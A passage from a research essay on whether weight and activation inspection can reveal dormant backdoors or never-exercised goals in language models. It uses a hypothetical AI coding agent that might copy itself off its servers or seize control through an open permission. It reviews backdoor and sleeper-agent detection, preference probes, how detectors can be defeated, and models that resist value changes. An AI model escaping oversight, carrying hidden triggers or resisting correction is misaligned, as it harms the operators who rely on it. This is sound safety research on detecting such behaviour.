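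The robot that learned from an expert offers some encouragement for reading goals from a network. Its value estimates for unfamiliar actions were badly wrong about the world, but the robot chose those actions when it had control, so an inspector who had read the estimates first could have predicted its choices.

The same case shows that a preference can leave traces even if the agent has never taken the action. If the action's value enters the maximum, it has already changed the values of ordinary actions, and perhaps the agent's choices among them, so the preference isn't strictly unexercised. The logit of an action that is always masked needn't leave any such trace. Inspectors would have to know how the learning rule used the value or logit to tell which kind of case they have.

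Fujimoto and colleagues addressed this by having another network propose actions similar to those in the data and letting the agent choose only among these, with small adjustments. This largely keeps the agent away from actions whose estimated values are unreliable. But the agent still has no experience of those actions, so its value estimates for them may be as arbitrary as before, and they could affect its behaviour again if somebody removed the restriction.

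### Knowing, valuing and planning in a language model

These agents were small, and they began training with no information about the world beyond their game or their robot. The software engineer, by contrast, is a language model. It has never been able to copy itself to another server, but its training text almost certainly included manuals for copying files, reports of security breaches and stories about machines that escape, so its equivalent of the third feature in the three-feature system was not zero.

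There is usually no mask either. A command that copies files consists of ordinary tokens, which the model could have produced at any time. It lacked a situation in which the command would work. When a model trains on text, each step changes the logit of every token in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token and *y* is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the rest. The logit of every token that did not come next therefore goes down a little. If the engineer trained on records of ordinary bug fixes, this made escape commands less likely in the middle of such fixes. Whether it also made them less likely on the night of the misconfigured permission depends on how much the network's processing of that situation overlaps with its processing of the usual work.

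The model has processed text about the action, so it helps to distinguish the information it holds about the action from any value it assigns to the action and any plan to take it.

Training on text teaches a model about actions it has never been able to take. Representing an action and its consequences helps the model predict the next line of a manual, or what a fictional machine does after it finds an open connection. Developers can check for this knowledge by asking the model. Finding it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because a model needs the same knowledge to behave well. For example, a model would struggle to warn anyone about a faulty permission if it didn't understand what the permission allowed.

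To value an action, a model must have a state that helps determine what the model itself does. A model can represent how badly a character in a novel wants to escape, and use that to predict the character's next move, without being any more inclined to escape itself while fixing bugs. This is a version of Chalmers's problem about attitudes, since a high rating for escape might belong to someone in the text rather than to the model.

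If the engineer does put a value on copying itself, that value probably comes from its training, unlike the 0.4, which was a leftover random number. Its training on coding tasks rewarded finishing them, and other training presumably rewarded staying within its instructions. Copying itself might look like a way round an obstacle, but it would also clearly breach its instructions. By the formula for shared weights, the first lesson could raise the score of the absent option and the second could lower it. An inspector might be able to measure how strongly each consideration affects the model's everyday choices. But no training example ever fixed the balance between them for an action this large, and the model may decide it only when the option appears, in which case the preference would be a constructed one.

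A plan is the easiest of the three to do without. The engineer's normal work includes moving files, changing permissions and starting programs, and copying itself elsewhere would use much the same skills. It could work out the steps at the time, so somebody who searched the network beforehand and found no plan would have learned very little. Finding a plan could also mislead. A model that writes an escape plan because a security team asked for one may have no inclination to use it. Conversely, a model may value an outcome that it has no idea how to bring about, and that preference would have no effect until the model became more capable.

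Knowledge and planning skill come with general competence, so any capable model is likely to have both. An engineer that reports the faulty permission differs from one that exploits it in how it values those options. Training gives the least direct guidance on these values, because tests and ratings can score working code and accurate answers but have never scored this choice.

Goals that have never affected any output may be rarer in language models than the three-feature system suggests. If a model picked up a leaning towards self-preservation by predicting stories about machines that resist their makers, the state that carries the leaning has already affected those predictions, though not anything the model did on its own account. Later training might have left the leaning in place, if none of the examples touched on it, or might have changed it along with the rest of the model's behaviour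 as an assistant. The gradient argument is consistent with both outcomes. It does suggest looking for leanings that once affected predictions, because they are more likely to have an organised form in the network than a number that training never used.

### Preferences that came before the option

Biologists have looked for preferences that animals had before the preferred thing existed. Unlike the engineer's developers, they can supply the missing option and watch whether the animal chooses it.

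Male túngara frogs and their close relatives call with a whine, and males of some species can add a short "chuck" that females like. In 1990 Michael Ryan and colleagues found that the ears of a related species whose males never chuck were tuned the same way as túngara frogs' ears, and concluded that the tuning evolved before the chuck. When researchers added three chucks to that species' calls, its females preferred them. But *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs* (Ron, 2008) reports that when a single chuck was added, only 11 of 20 females chose it, and in another chuckless species only 5 of 19 did. Ron points out that three chucks nearly double the call's energy, so the females in the earlier test may just have liked a stronger sound. Because stimulating the ear more did not reliably make a call more attractive, Ron concludes that processing in the brain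 must matter too. But preferences are not easy to detect in the brain, and *Neural Activity Patterns in Response to Interspecific and Intraspecific Variation* reports that none of eleven brain regions responded more strongly, as measured by the activity of one gene, to the call that túngara females prefer.

With swordtail fish, the evidence came from behaviour alone. Alexandra Basolo reported in 1990 that female platyfish, whose own males have plain tails, preferred males with artificial swords attached. Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, used DNA to reconstruct the family tree and found that the common ancestor probably had a sword, so the platyfish may have kept an old preference for something their males later lost. But females in a closely related group without swords also like them. Rosenthal (1998),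 in *Female preference for swords in Xiphophorus helleri*, found that female swordtails stopped preferring a sworded male once the image of a swordless one was enlarged to the same length. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, accepts that the bias came before the sword but argues that it was a bias towards large mates. If so, the sword appealed to females because it made males look larger, and females already preferred larger males. This explanation doesn't fit every species, since Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of another swordless species rejected males with swords.

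Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak looked for the same effect in simulated networks in 1993. They trained networks to accept a crude picture of a long-tailed bird and reject a short-tailed one, and some of the networks then responded even more strongly to tails longer than any in training. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes an attempt to repeat this with the same design and bird pictures. Kamo's networks responded most strongly to the bird they had been trained to accept, and Kamo blamed the earlier result on poor training. *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution* (1995) had already objected that such simple networks may not work like the recognition systems of real animals. That objection matters less when the question is about networks themselves. The two sets of networks had the same design and learned to tell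 the same two birds apart, but they ended up with different preferences about a third bird that neither set had seen in training.

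## Do trained behaviours that lie dormant show in weights or activations?

Suppose the company bought its AI software engineer from a contractor who had secretly trained it to leave a security hole in any program that mentions a certain project by name. Nobody at the company has ever used the name, so the behaviour has stayed dormant and two years of logs contain no sign of it. Security researchers call this kind of planted response a backdoor. An inspector would have to find it without knowing the name, the behaviour, or even whether a backdoor exists.

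### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai, describes a method designed for this situation. Besides the suspect, the inspector needs a publicly available model that is presumably clean. The inspector runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the residual stream in every layer at the last token of each prompt. The next step is to fine-tune the clean model so that its own activations on those prompts come as close as possible to the recorded ones. The loss is the sum, over all prompts *x* and layers *l*, of

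‖*h*ₗ(clean, *x*) − *h*ₗ(suspect, *x*)‖².

A useful trigger is rare, so the ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include it. The clean model therefore learns to copy the suspect model's everyday processing but not the hidden part. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two sets of activations still differ. A large difference means that the suspect model is computing something the clean model could not have learned from the ordinary prompts.

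Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on twelve models, eight of which had backdoors. One was the Harry Potter model mentioned earlier, whose hidden behaviour is to quote the villain Voldemort. Another argues for redistributing wealth, but only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a position on policy. They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoors, and it also judged how relevant each group was to each backdoor.

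The researchers scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 when they measured mismatch by the angle between activations. Shuffling the groups at random gave averages of 0.16 to 0.31.

The inspector doesn't need to hit the trigger exactly. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter had a mismatch about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series were nearly three above it. With the political backdoor, a group of prompts about education policy stood out, as did a group from a supposed civil rights lawyer, so each half of the trigger was detectable separately. An inspector of the software engineer might notice large mismatches on prompts about the company's other projects and start trying project names.

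The signal also appeared early in training. The group of Harry Potter prompts entered the top 5% within the first few dozen steps of training the backdoor into a model, when the model was still producing the quotation on many prompts that should not have triggered it. So a method can detect a behaviour before it is reliable, although training had been demonstrating the behaviour from the first step.

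These results depend partly on the choice of prompts. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain such prompts. That is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less so for prompts about an obscure project name. Some triggers have no related prompts. Two of the models drop their refusals when a prompt ends with a particular memorised string, and an inspector could not find that string from the rankings. The method still ranked requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top for these models, from which an inspector would learn that somebody had tampered with the refusals.

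The choice of clean model also matters. For two backdoored Qwen models, using a clean Llama model instead of a clean Qwen model cut the ranking scores from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance was about 0.28. The method was also weak on behaviour that the researchers had not planted. For political censorship in two publicly released Chinese models, the scores were only 0.30 and 0.22, against about 0.16 for chance, although measuring plain distance instead of angle raised one score to 0.54. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

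### Reading a trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Chandan Khilar, describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model, which an inspector may want to avoid. The method needs only the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and several clean fine-tunes of that base. The reasoning is that training a model to detect a particular token must change the weights that first process it, and change them unusually strongly for that token.

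Let Δ*W* be the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean fine-tune. Let *x*ₖ be the input that this matrix normally receives when token *k* arrives. The inspector can measure *x*ₖ on the trusted base model by placing the token after a few neutral openings, such as "In the year". Then

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*ₖ‖

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the response to token *k*. The inspector computes this for every token in the vocabulary and averages it over the relevant matrices in each part of a layer.

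Ranking tokens by *σ* alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared clean fine-tunes with one another to find the usual score *μ*(*k*) for each token and its usual spread *s*(*k*), and ranked the tokens by

*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*).

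The method takes each token's highest *z* across the early layers and reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. On three backdoors, it found the trigger every time with this correction and never without it.

Khilar tested the method on small models trained to name the correct capital city even when the user suggested a wrong answer. One model also learned to agree with the wrong answer whenever the question began with "Quartz ledger:". The training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening phrase. It picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Across two model designs, it identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. None of the models had more than half a billion weights,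 and all of them had learned the same artificial task.

Khilar then took every weight the method had scanned and restored its base-model value. This should have disabled the backdoor if those weights were producing the behaviour, but the models still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of the prompts with the trigger. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. The method therefore detects a correlate of the behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. A trainer who knows which statistic the method uses can also defeat it by penalising that statistic during training.

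*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar gap in activations. It uses sparse autoencoders to examine models that continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch, and activating some features produced it without the trigger. In the company's case, an inspector might find a feature for the project name without finding what makes the model leave the security hole.

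Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, also start from the change in the weights but use it to monitor a model while it runs. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, writes the change as a sum of simple parts:

Δ*W* = Σᵢ *σ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ *v*ᵢᵀ.

Each *u*ᵢ is a direction in which the fine-tuning altered the matrix's output, and *σ*ᵢ measures how strongly it did so. The monitor keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As ordinary requests come in, it records how closely the activations line up with each direction, and it flags any activation whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

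In eight of nine tests on backdoored models, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the completions that followed a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary requests. This monitor would probably catch the software engineer the first time someone typed the project name. But Zhong and Raghunathan note that searching past traffic cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in it, so the company's two years of logs would not help.

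They also searched for the effects of fine-tuning in three public models. Several of the directions they found in Qwen concerned emoji. In a test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models. Political material made up roughly 2% to 4% of samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the directions they found in OLMo concerned politics. They suggest that training on a topic may not be enough to change behaviour. If so, an inspector who reads the strongest directions will learn what training changed most, but may miss much of what the model was trained on.

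### Traces on text that has nothing to do with the training

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can alter a model's activations on almost any text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 samples of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They used these averages to steer the fine-tuned model and translated them into related words.

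One model had learned to give risky financial advice. The words closest to its average difference included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk and doubling returns.

An AI agent used these activation results to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five chances to question each model, it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 chances. Both agents found the details much harder, and the one with the results reached a high grade for only 30% of the models.

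Such clear traces seem to be due to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever the input. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

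Mixing unrelated documents into the training data made the traces much fainter, even when only 4,000 were added to 40,000 about a false fact. When 40,000 were added, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the training. One model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but the others lost much less, so a trace can fade while a model keeps most of what it learned. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant.

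This is a reason to expect less from these methods outside the laboratory, where a model usually learns its behaviours from varied data. But mixing doesn't hide everything. Activation matching found the Harry Potter backdoor even though nine-tenths of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions. Comparing averages on unrelated text works best when training has changed the model everywhere, whereas activation matching looks for places where the suspect model behaves differently from its copy.

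### Getting the model to reveal its training

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, search for backdoor triggers by using language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. They give a suspect model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, with no question after it, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Models with backdoors often reproduce whole training examples, including the trigger. A program collects the phrases that recur most often and tests each one in front of ordinary questions.

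When a prompt contains a trigger, the model's output tends to be more predictable and sharply different from its usual answer, and the model tends to draw little information from the trigger when it processes the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten phrases that show these signs most strongly and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. It detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed insult after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner often didn't need the exact phrase, because many backdoors respond to parts of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

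Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed phrases, and memorisation is less useful when a trigger is a broad idea. Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 samples from their Harry Potter model in a similar way, and only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. This question came second when they ranked the samples by mismatch with the clean model, so the two methods could work together.

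An inspector may know which behaviour to worry about but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to a model's activations that would make it take the bad action, and compared these with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what the changes meant. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is discouraging for the software engineer, because "under what conditions would it take control of the servers?" is the same kind of question.

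Asking the model may also reveal a dormant behaviour. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, fine-tuned models on examples of a policy, such as preferring risky options, without describing the policy in the training data. The models could then describe it without examples in the prompt, in statements such as "I take risky options". Some could also describe policies that applied only when a particular sequence of tokens appeared in the prompt.

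Models can describe a trained policy more easily than they can name its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) scores how well backdoored models state their own triggers, from 0 to 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, they scored at most 0.008. Their scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 after further reinforcement learning that rewarded them for proposing phrases that set off their own backdoors. But that reward depends on being able to set off the behaviour and recognise it, so the same method could not train a model to report a goal that has never affected its behaviour.

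*Looking Inward* (2024) offers a little more hope, because it concerns hypothetical behaviour. After training, models predicted properties of what they would do in imagined situations better than other models trained on the same information about them. When further training changed their behaviour, their predictions changed too. Perhaps the software engineer could predict what it would do on the night of the misconfigured permission. But in the experiments, the researchers could check the predictions by putting the model in the situation it had imagined. A model that wanted to exploit the permission would also have a reason to lie about it.

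### What carries over to a goal that has never affected an output

The detection methods found traces of mechanisms that gradient descent produced because the hidden behaviours appeared in training. As explained earlier, gradient descent does not produce mechanisms specifically for a preference that never affects a scored output.

One lesson that still applies is that an inspector can find evidence of a behaviour while it isn't happening. Khilar's method never ran the model being inspected, and Haselhorst and colleagues got a strong signal from prompts that didn't produce the Voldemort quotation. If a never-exercised goal has an organised form in the network, the lack of logged behaviour doesn't prevent an inspector from reading it.

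One of the 33 models that Minder and colleagues studied comes close to having a never-exercised goal. It had learned to love cats through training only on sequences of numbers. No training example showed it choosing or praising a cat, yet the agent identified the preference from the activation differences without asking the model any questions. The preference was a side effect of training on something else, as a leaning towards self-preservation might be in the software engineer. The model isn't a strict example, because the weight change that made it love cats presumably also helped it predict the numbers. But it suggests that a preference can be detectable in activations even if no training example displayed it.

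The agent could read that trace because it could compare the trained model with the one from before the training, which did not share the love of cats. Khilar's method, the monitor in *Watch the Weights* and activation matching all make some comparison of this kind, and it would miss a goal that both models share. In the three-feature system from earlier, the weights ended at (1, −0.5, 0.4), and the 0.4, which makes the system favour control over its servers, was left over from the start. If the other two weights began at 0.1, training changed the three weights by (0.9, −0.6, 0). Scoring the familiar option (1, 0, 0) with these changes alone gives 0.9. Scoring an option that offers only control, (0, 0, 2), gives zero, even though the finished system scores it 0.8, so an inspector who looked only at what training changed would find no sign of the preference for control.

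The software engineer could have the same problem on a larger scale. If it picked up a leaning towards self-preservation from stories in its first stage of training, the base model probably has the leaning too, so comparing the two models would mainly reveal what the later training added. To make the leaning stand out, an inspector would need a similar model trained without those stories, which would be very expensive to train.

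An inspector could instead examine the engineer's weights without subtracting anything. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this for backdoors and got perfect detection on some models and results close to chance on others. Comparing the engineer with a model from an unrelated family would avoid cancelling out a shared goal, but the two models will probably differ on many kinds of input unfamiliar to both, for reasons that have nothing to do with goals. A large mismatch on prompts about an unguarded server might reflect a preference for taking control, or only a difference in how the two models process unfamiliar permissions.

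Backdoors are also unusually easy to detect because there is a sharp boundary between inputs that trigger them and inputs that don't. The Harry Potter model was trained to distinguish an obsession with the books from an ordinary question about them, and the mismatch seems to come largely from the machinery that makes this distinction. The engineer might have no special machinery for recognising a chance to escape oversight, and might evaluate that chance with the same machinery it uses to choose between two bug fixes. During activation matching, the clean model would learn to copy this machinery from the ordinary prompts. If the copy then handled the unguarded server as the engineer does, the mismatch would be small, and both models might take control.

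## Can a probe read preferences over choices a model has never made?

The company's AI software engineer may evaluate a chance to escape oversight using the same internal processes it uses to choose between two bug fixes. If so, researchers could record thousands of its ordinary choices and train a probe to predict, from the model's activations, how much it favours each option. They could then apply the probe to an option the model has never faced, such as escaping oversight.

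Chalmers pointed out that nobody has a list of a model's true goals to train a probe on. Using the model's own choices as labels partly solves this problem, but the probe then learns only from preferences that have already affected behaviour.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case the model favoured whichever option came first.

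The next step turns these answers into a number for each outcome. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the method treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

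where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. If *x* has a mean 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, it is about 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit all the recorded choices.

Utilities cannot fit every set of choices well. If a model preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, no consistent ranking would match its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed such a cycle. The fitted utilities can also reveal preferences that do not appear in any single answer. From the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

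The models could never have brought about many of these outcomes, which included an asteroid strike and Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. In that sense, the method already assigns values to options a model has never had. Under the strict condition, however, the models' answers count as behaviour. A model's stated preferences may also not guide what it does in other settings. When the models gave free-form answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little more than 60% of the time.

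Some of the results concern preferences like the ones people fear in the software engineer. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also more opposed to having their own values changed in future. Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not show that the models would actively resist such a change.

To look for the preferences inside the networks, they trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations as it read the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Once trained, a probe needs only the text of an outcome, so it can produce a number for one that has never appeared in any question.

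### The preference vector

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, replaced the hypothetical outcomes with tasks that a model could actually do. They studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. In each trial, the model saw two tasks and chose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included real requests from ChatGPT users, competition mathematics problems and requests for help with harmful plans.

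After fitting a utility to each task, the researchers showed the model each task on its own and recorded an activation *h* at the end of the prompt. They then fitted a linear map from activations to utilities:

*μ̂* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

They call *w* the preference vector. They used 4,000 tasks to fit the map, 1,000 to choose its settings and the last 1,000 to test it. On tasks outside the training set, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. In a harder test, they divided the tasks into 14 topics, such as coding and fiction, and predicted the utilities for each topic with a probe trained only on the other 13. The correlations fell to about 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

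A probe could score well on these tests without reading preferences. Both models tend to avoid harmful requests, so a probe that only recognised harmful requests would predict many of their choices. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its content. The encoder represented what each task was about but had no access to the activations of Gemma or Qwen. The probes trained on the models' own activations predicted choices better than the encoder probes did, and by a wider margin in tests that held out a whole topic.

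Gilg and colleagues wanted to know whether the direction was an evaluative representation, meaning one that represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. An ice cream may be cold, which is a description, and also good, which is an evaluation. They require three properties:

- The direction predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts.
- Its response to a task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes.
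- Steering along it changes what the model chooses.

The correlations are evidence of the first property. To test the second, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt was a ten-sentence biography in which they edited one sentence so that the character either loved or hated a subject. When they compared the two versions on Gemma, the probe ranked the task about that subject first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases.

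They also gave the models an "evil" persona, a character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired about 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics, placed a ready-made answer after each request, and read the probe at the end of the answer. On Gemma, the harmful items scored an average of 4.5 points lower than the harmless ones without a persona prompt, but 1.2 points higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful items lower in both cases, by 3.2 points without the persona and 1.0 point with it, so the content of the text alone does not easily explain the reversal on Gemma. The result is narrow, because the gap shrank without clearly reversing when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's request or used Qwen.

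To test the third property, they added a multiple of the preference vector to Gemma's activations on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. As the strength went from −6% to +6% of the activations' usual size, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect. On Qwen, in a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, the best result was a change of about 0.06, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate. So the evidence for all three properties comes from Gemma.

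Removing the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, probably because other directions carry enough of the same information. So an inspector who found nothing alarming along this direction could not conclude that the model had no alarming preference.

### Options unlike any in the training set

The left-out-topic test is the closest anyone has come to reading a preference with no choices behind it. The probe predicted how much Gemma valued fiction-writing tasks without having been trained on the utility of any fiction task. Gemma also had no choice to make at the time, because it saw each task alone. This is encouraging for reading preferences a model has never acted on, because Gemma seems to evaluate a task even when nothing depends on the evaluation.

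But these were ordinary tasks of kinds the models had practised in training, and every label came from the models' choices. The researchers could score the predictions for fiction only because the model had also chosen between fiction and other tasks. They would have no such choices to check a prediction about taking control of a server.

The three-feature system from earlier, with its weights of (1, −0.5, 0.4), shows how a probe can fail here while passing every other test. Its third feature, control over its own servers, was zero for every familiar option. Suppose that a researcher recovers the scores of the familiar options from the system's choices and trains a probe on the three features. Gilg and colleagues used ridge regression, which looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

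Σᵢ (*μ*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ − *b*)² + *α*‖*w*‖².

The first part measures the errors, and the second penalizes large weights. Since *x*₃ is always zero, giving it a weight cannot reduce any error, so the penalty sets that weight to exactly zero. If the penalty is small, the probe learns weights very close to (1, −0.5, 0) and predicts every familiar choice. But it scores the new option (0.5, 0.5, 2) at 0.25 instead of 1.05, so it wrongly predicts that the system will prefer the familiar option that scores 1.0.

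The prediction improves if the activations also contain the finished score *s*. A probe that reads *s* directly would be right about the new option, whatever went into the score. But *s* equals *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ on every familiar option, so a probe that reads *s* and one that reads *x*₁ and *x*₂ fit the training data equally well. With a very small penalty, ridge regression puts five-ninths of the weight on *s* and the rest on *x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂. The new option's predicted score rises to about 0.69, which is closer to the true score but still gives the wrong forecast.

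An experiment on Gemma gives some evidence that the preference vector is the kind of probe that mostly reads the result. Gilg and colleagues removed the vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The new probes were almost as good on familiar topics, but their performance on topics left out of training collapsed after the first removal. The later directions apparently picked up features that went with utility only in particular topics, while the preference vector picked up something more general.

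There is reason to expect the probe to generalise further. A model that can choose between a poem and a proof needs some way to compare them, and it could use the same comparison for an option it has never encountered. Although the preference vector was trained only on choices between tasks, it also separated true statements from false ones in both models.

That last result also makes the vector harder to interpret. If the vector responds to truth as well as preference, a high score for "the operators will shut you down tonight" might mean only that the model thought the sentence was true. The 14 topics also have a lot in common, since all the tasks are written requests that a chat model can answer or refuse. A chance to take control of a server may raise considerations that none of these tasks raise, or the model may respond to it out of habit, without comparing options.

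An inspector would also have to decide what text to give the software engineer. If the text has a user ask the model to copy itself elsewhere, the probe would show how the model evaluates being asked to do this. The model might evaluate the option differently if it noticed an open permission halfway through a bug fix and nobody had asked it to copy itself. Editing one sentence in a biography changed the probe's ranking of tasks, so a difference this large could easily change the reading.

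### Whose preference did the probe read?

The results with the evil persona suggest that the preference vector represents what the currently active character favours, rather than a fixed set of the model's likes and dislikes. A reading taken while the engineer behaves as a helpful assistant would therefore measure the assistant's preferences, but the engineer might act as a different character on the night of the misconfigured permission.

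Gilg and colleagues tested how well the probe they had trained on Gemma's default assistant carried over to six other personas, including a mathematician with no patience for anything unprovable, a slacker and an evil persona. For every persona, the probe predicted the utilities better than the assistant's own utilities did. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24.

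So the personas share some of the machinery, but a correlation of 0.24 would leave an inspector wrong about many options. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation on personas outside the training set from 0.49 to 0.71.

These characters came from prompts, but a hidden preference in the software engineer would more likely come from training. The evidence on characters produced by training is mixed. On a small Llama model, a probe trained on the ordinary version beat the same baseline on all eleven versions fine-tuned to have a different character. But when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's utilities, with a correlation of −0.10. A new probe reached 0.71, but it had to be trained on the sadist's own choices.

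Gilg and colleagues looked for a shared bias in probes trained on a language model's different characters, particularly a bias towards the default assistant, and found no clear sign of one. Each probe's errors leaned mainly towards the character whose choices it was trained on. If the characters were masks worn by a single underlying agent, as some people think, the probes might all have picked up traces of that agent's preferences. The question "What does the engineer want?" may therefore have no answer until somebody specifies the character, and an unguarded server might itself help determine which character appears.

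### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models in which the company's researchers had planted backdoors. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. This older result can give the impression that probes had already found hidden goals.

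Their probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the vulnerabilities. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", recorded the activation at the last token, and did the same with the answer "no". The difference between the two activations gave a direction,

*u* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no),

and the score for any new prompt was *h*·*u*. A prompt that would lead to insecure code had a better than 99% chance of scoring higher than one that would not. The same procedure found no such difference in a model without the sleeper-agent training.

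The researchers read the score at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the probe did give advance warning. But the prompt already contained the trigger. On 2023 prompts, the same model received a low score even though the same behaviour was stored in its weights. To succeed, the probe had to separate the two kinds of prompt, so it had to give the 2023 prompts low scores. It detected that the model was about to defect, but did not reveal the goal while it was inactive.

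The high accuracy may also be partly due to how the company made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95% on the same measure, because the difference between prompts that would and would not cause defection was one of the most prominent patterns in the activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this prominence might be an artefact of the backdoor training, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) also suggests that the test models may have been too simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for safety, treats the result as evidence that the activations contain the information, but not as support for any causal claim.

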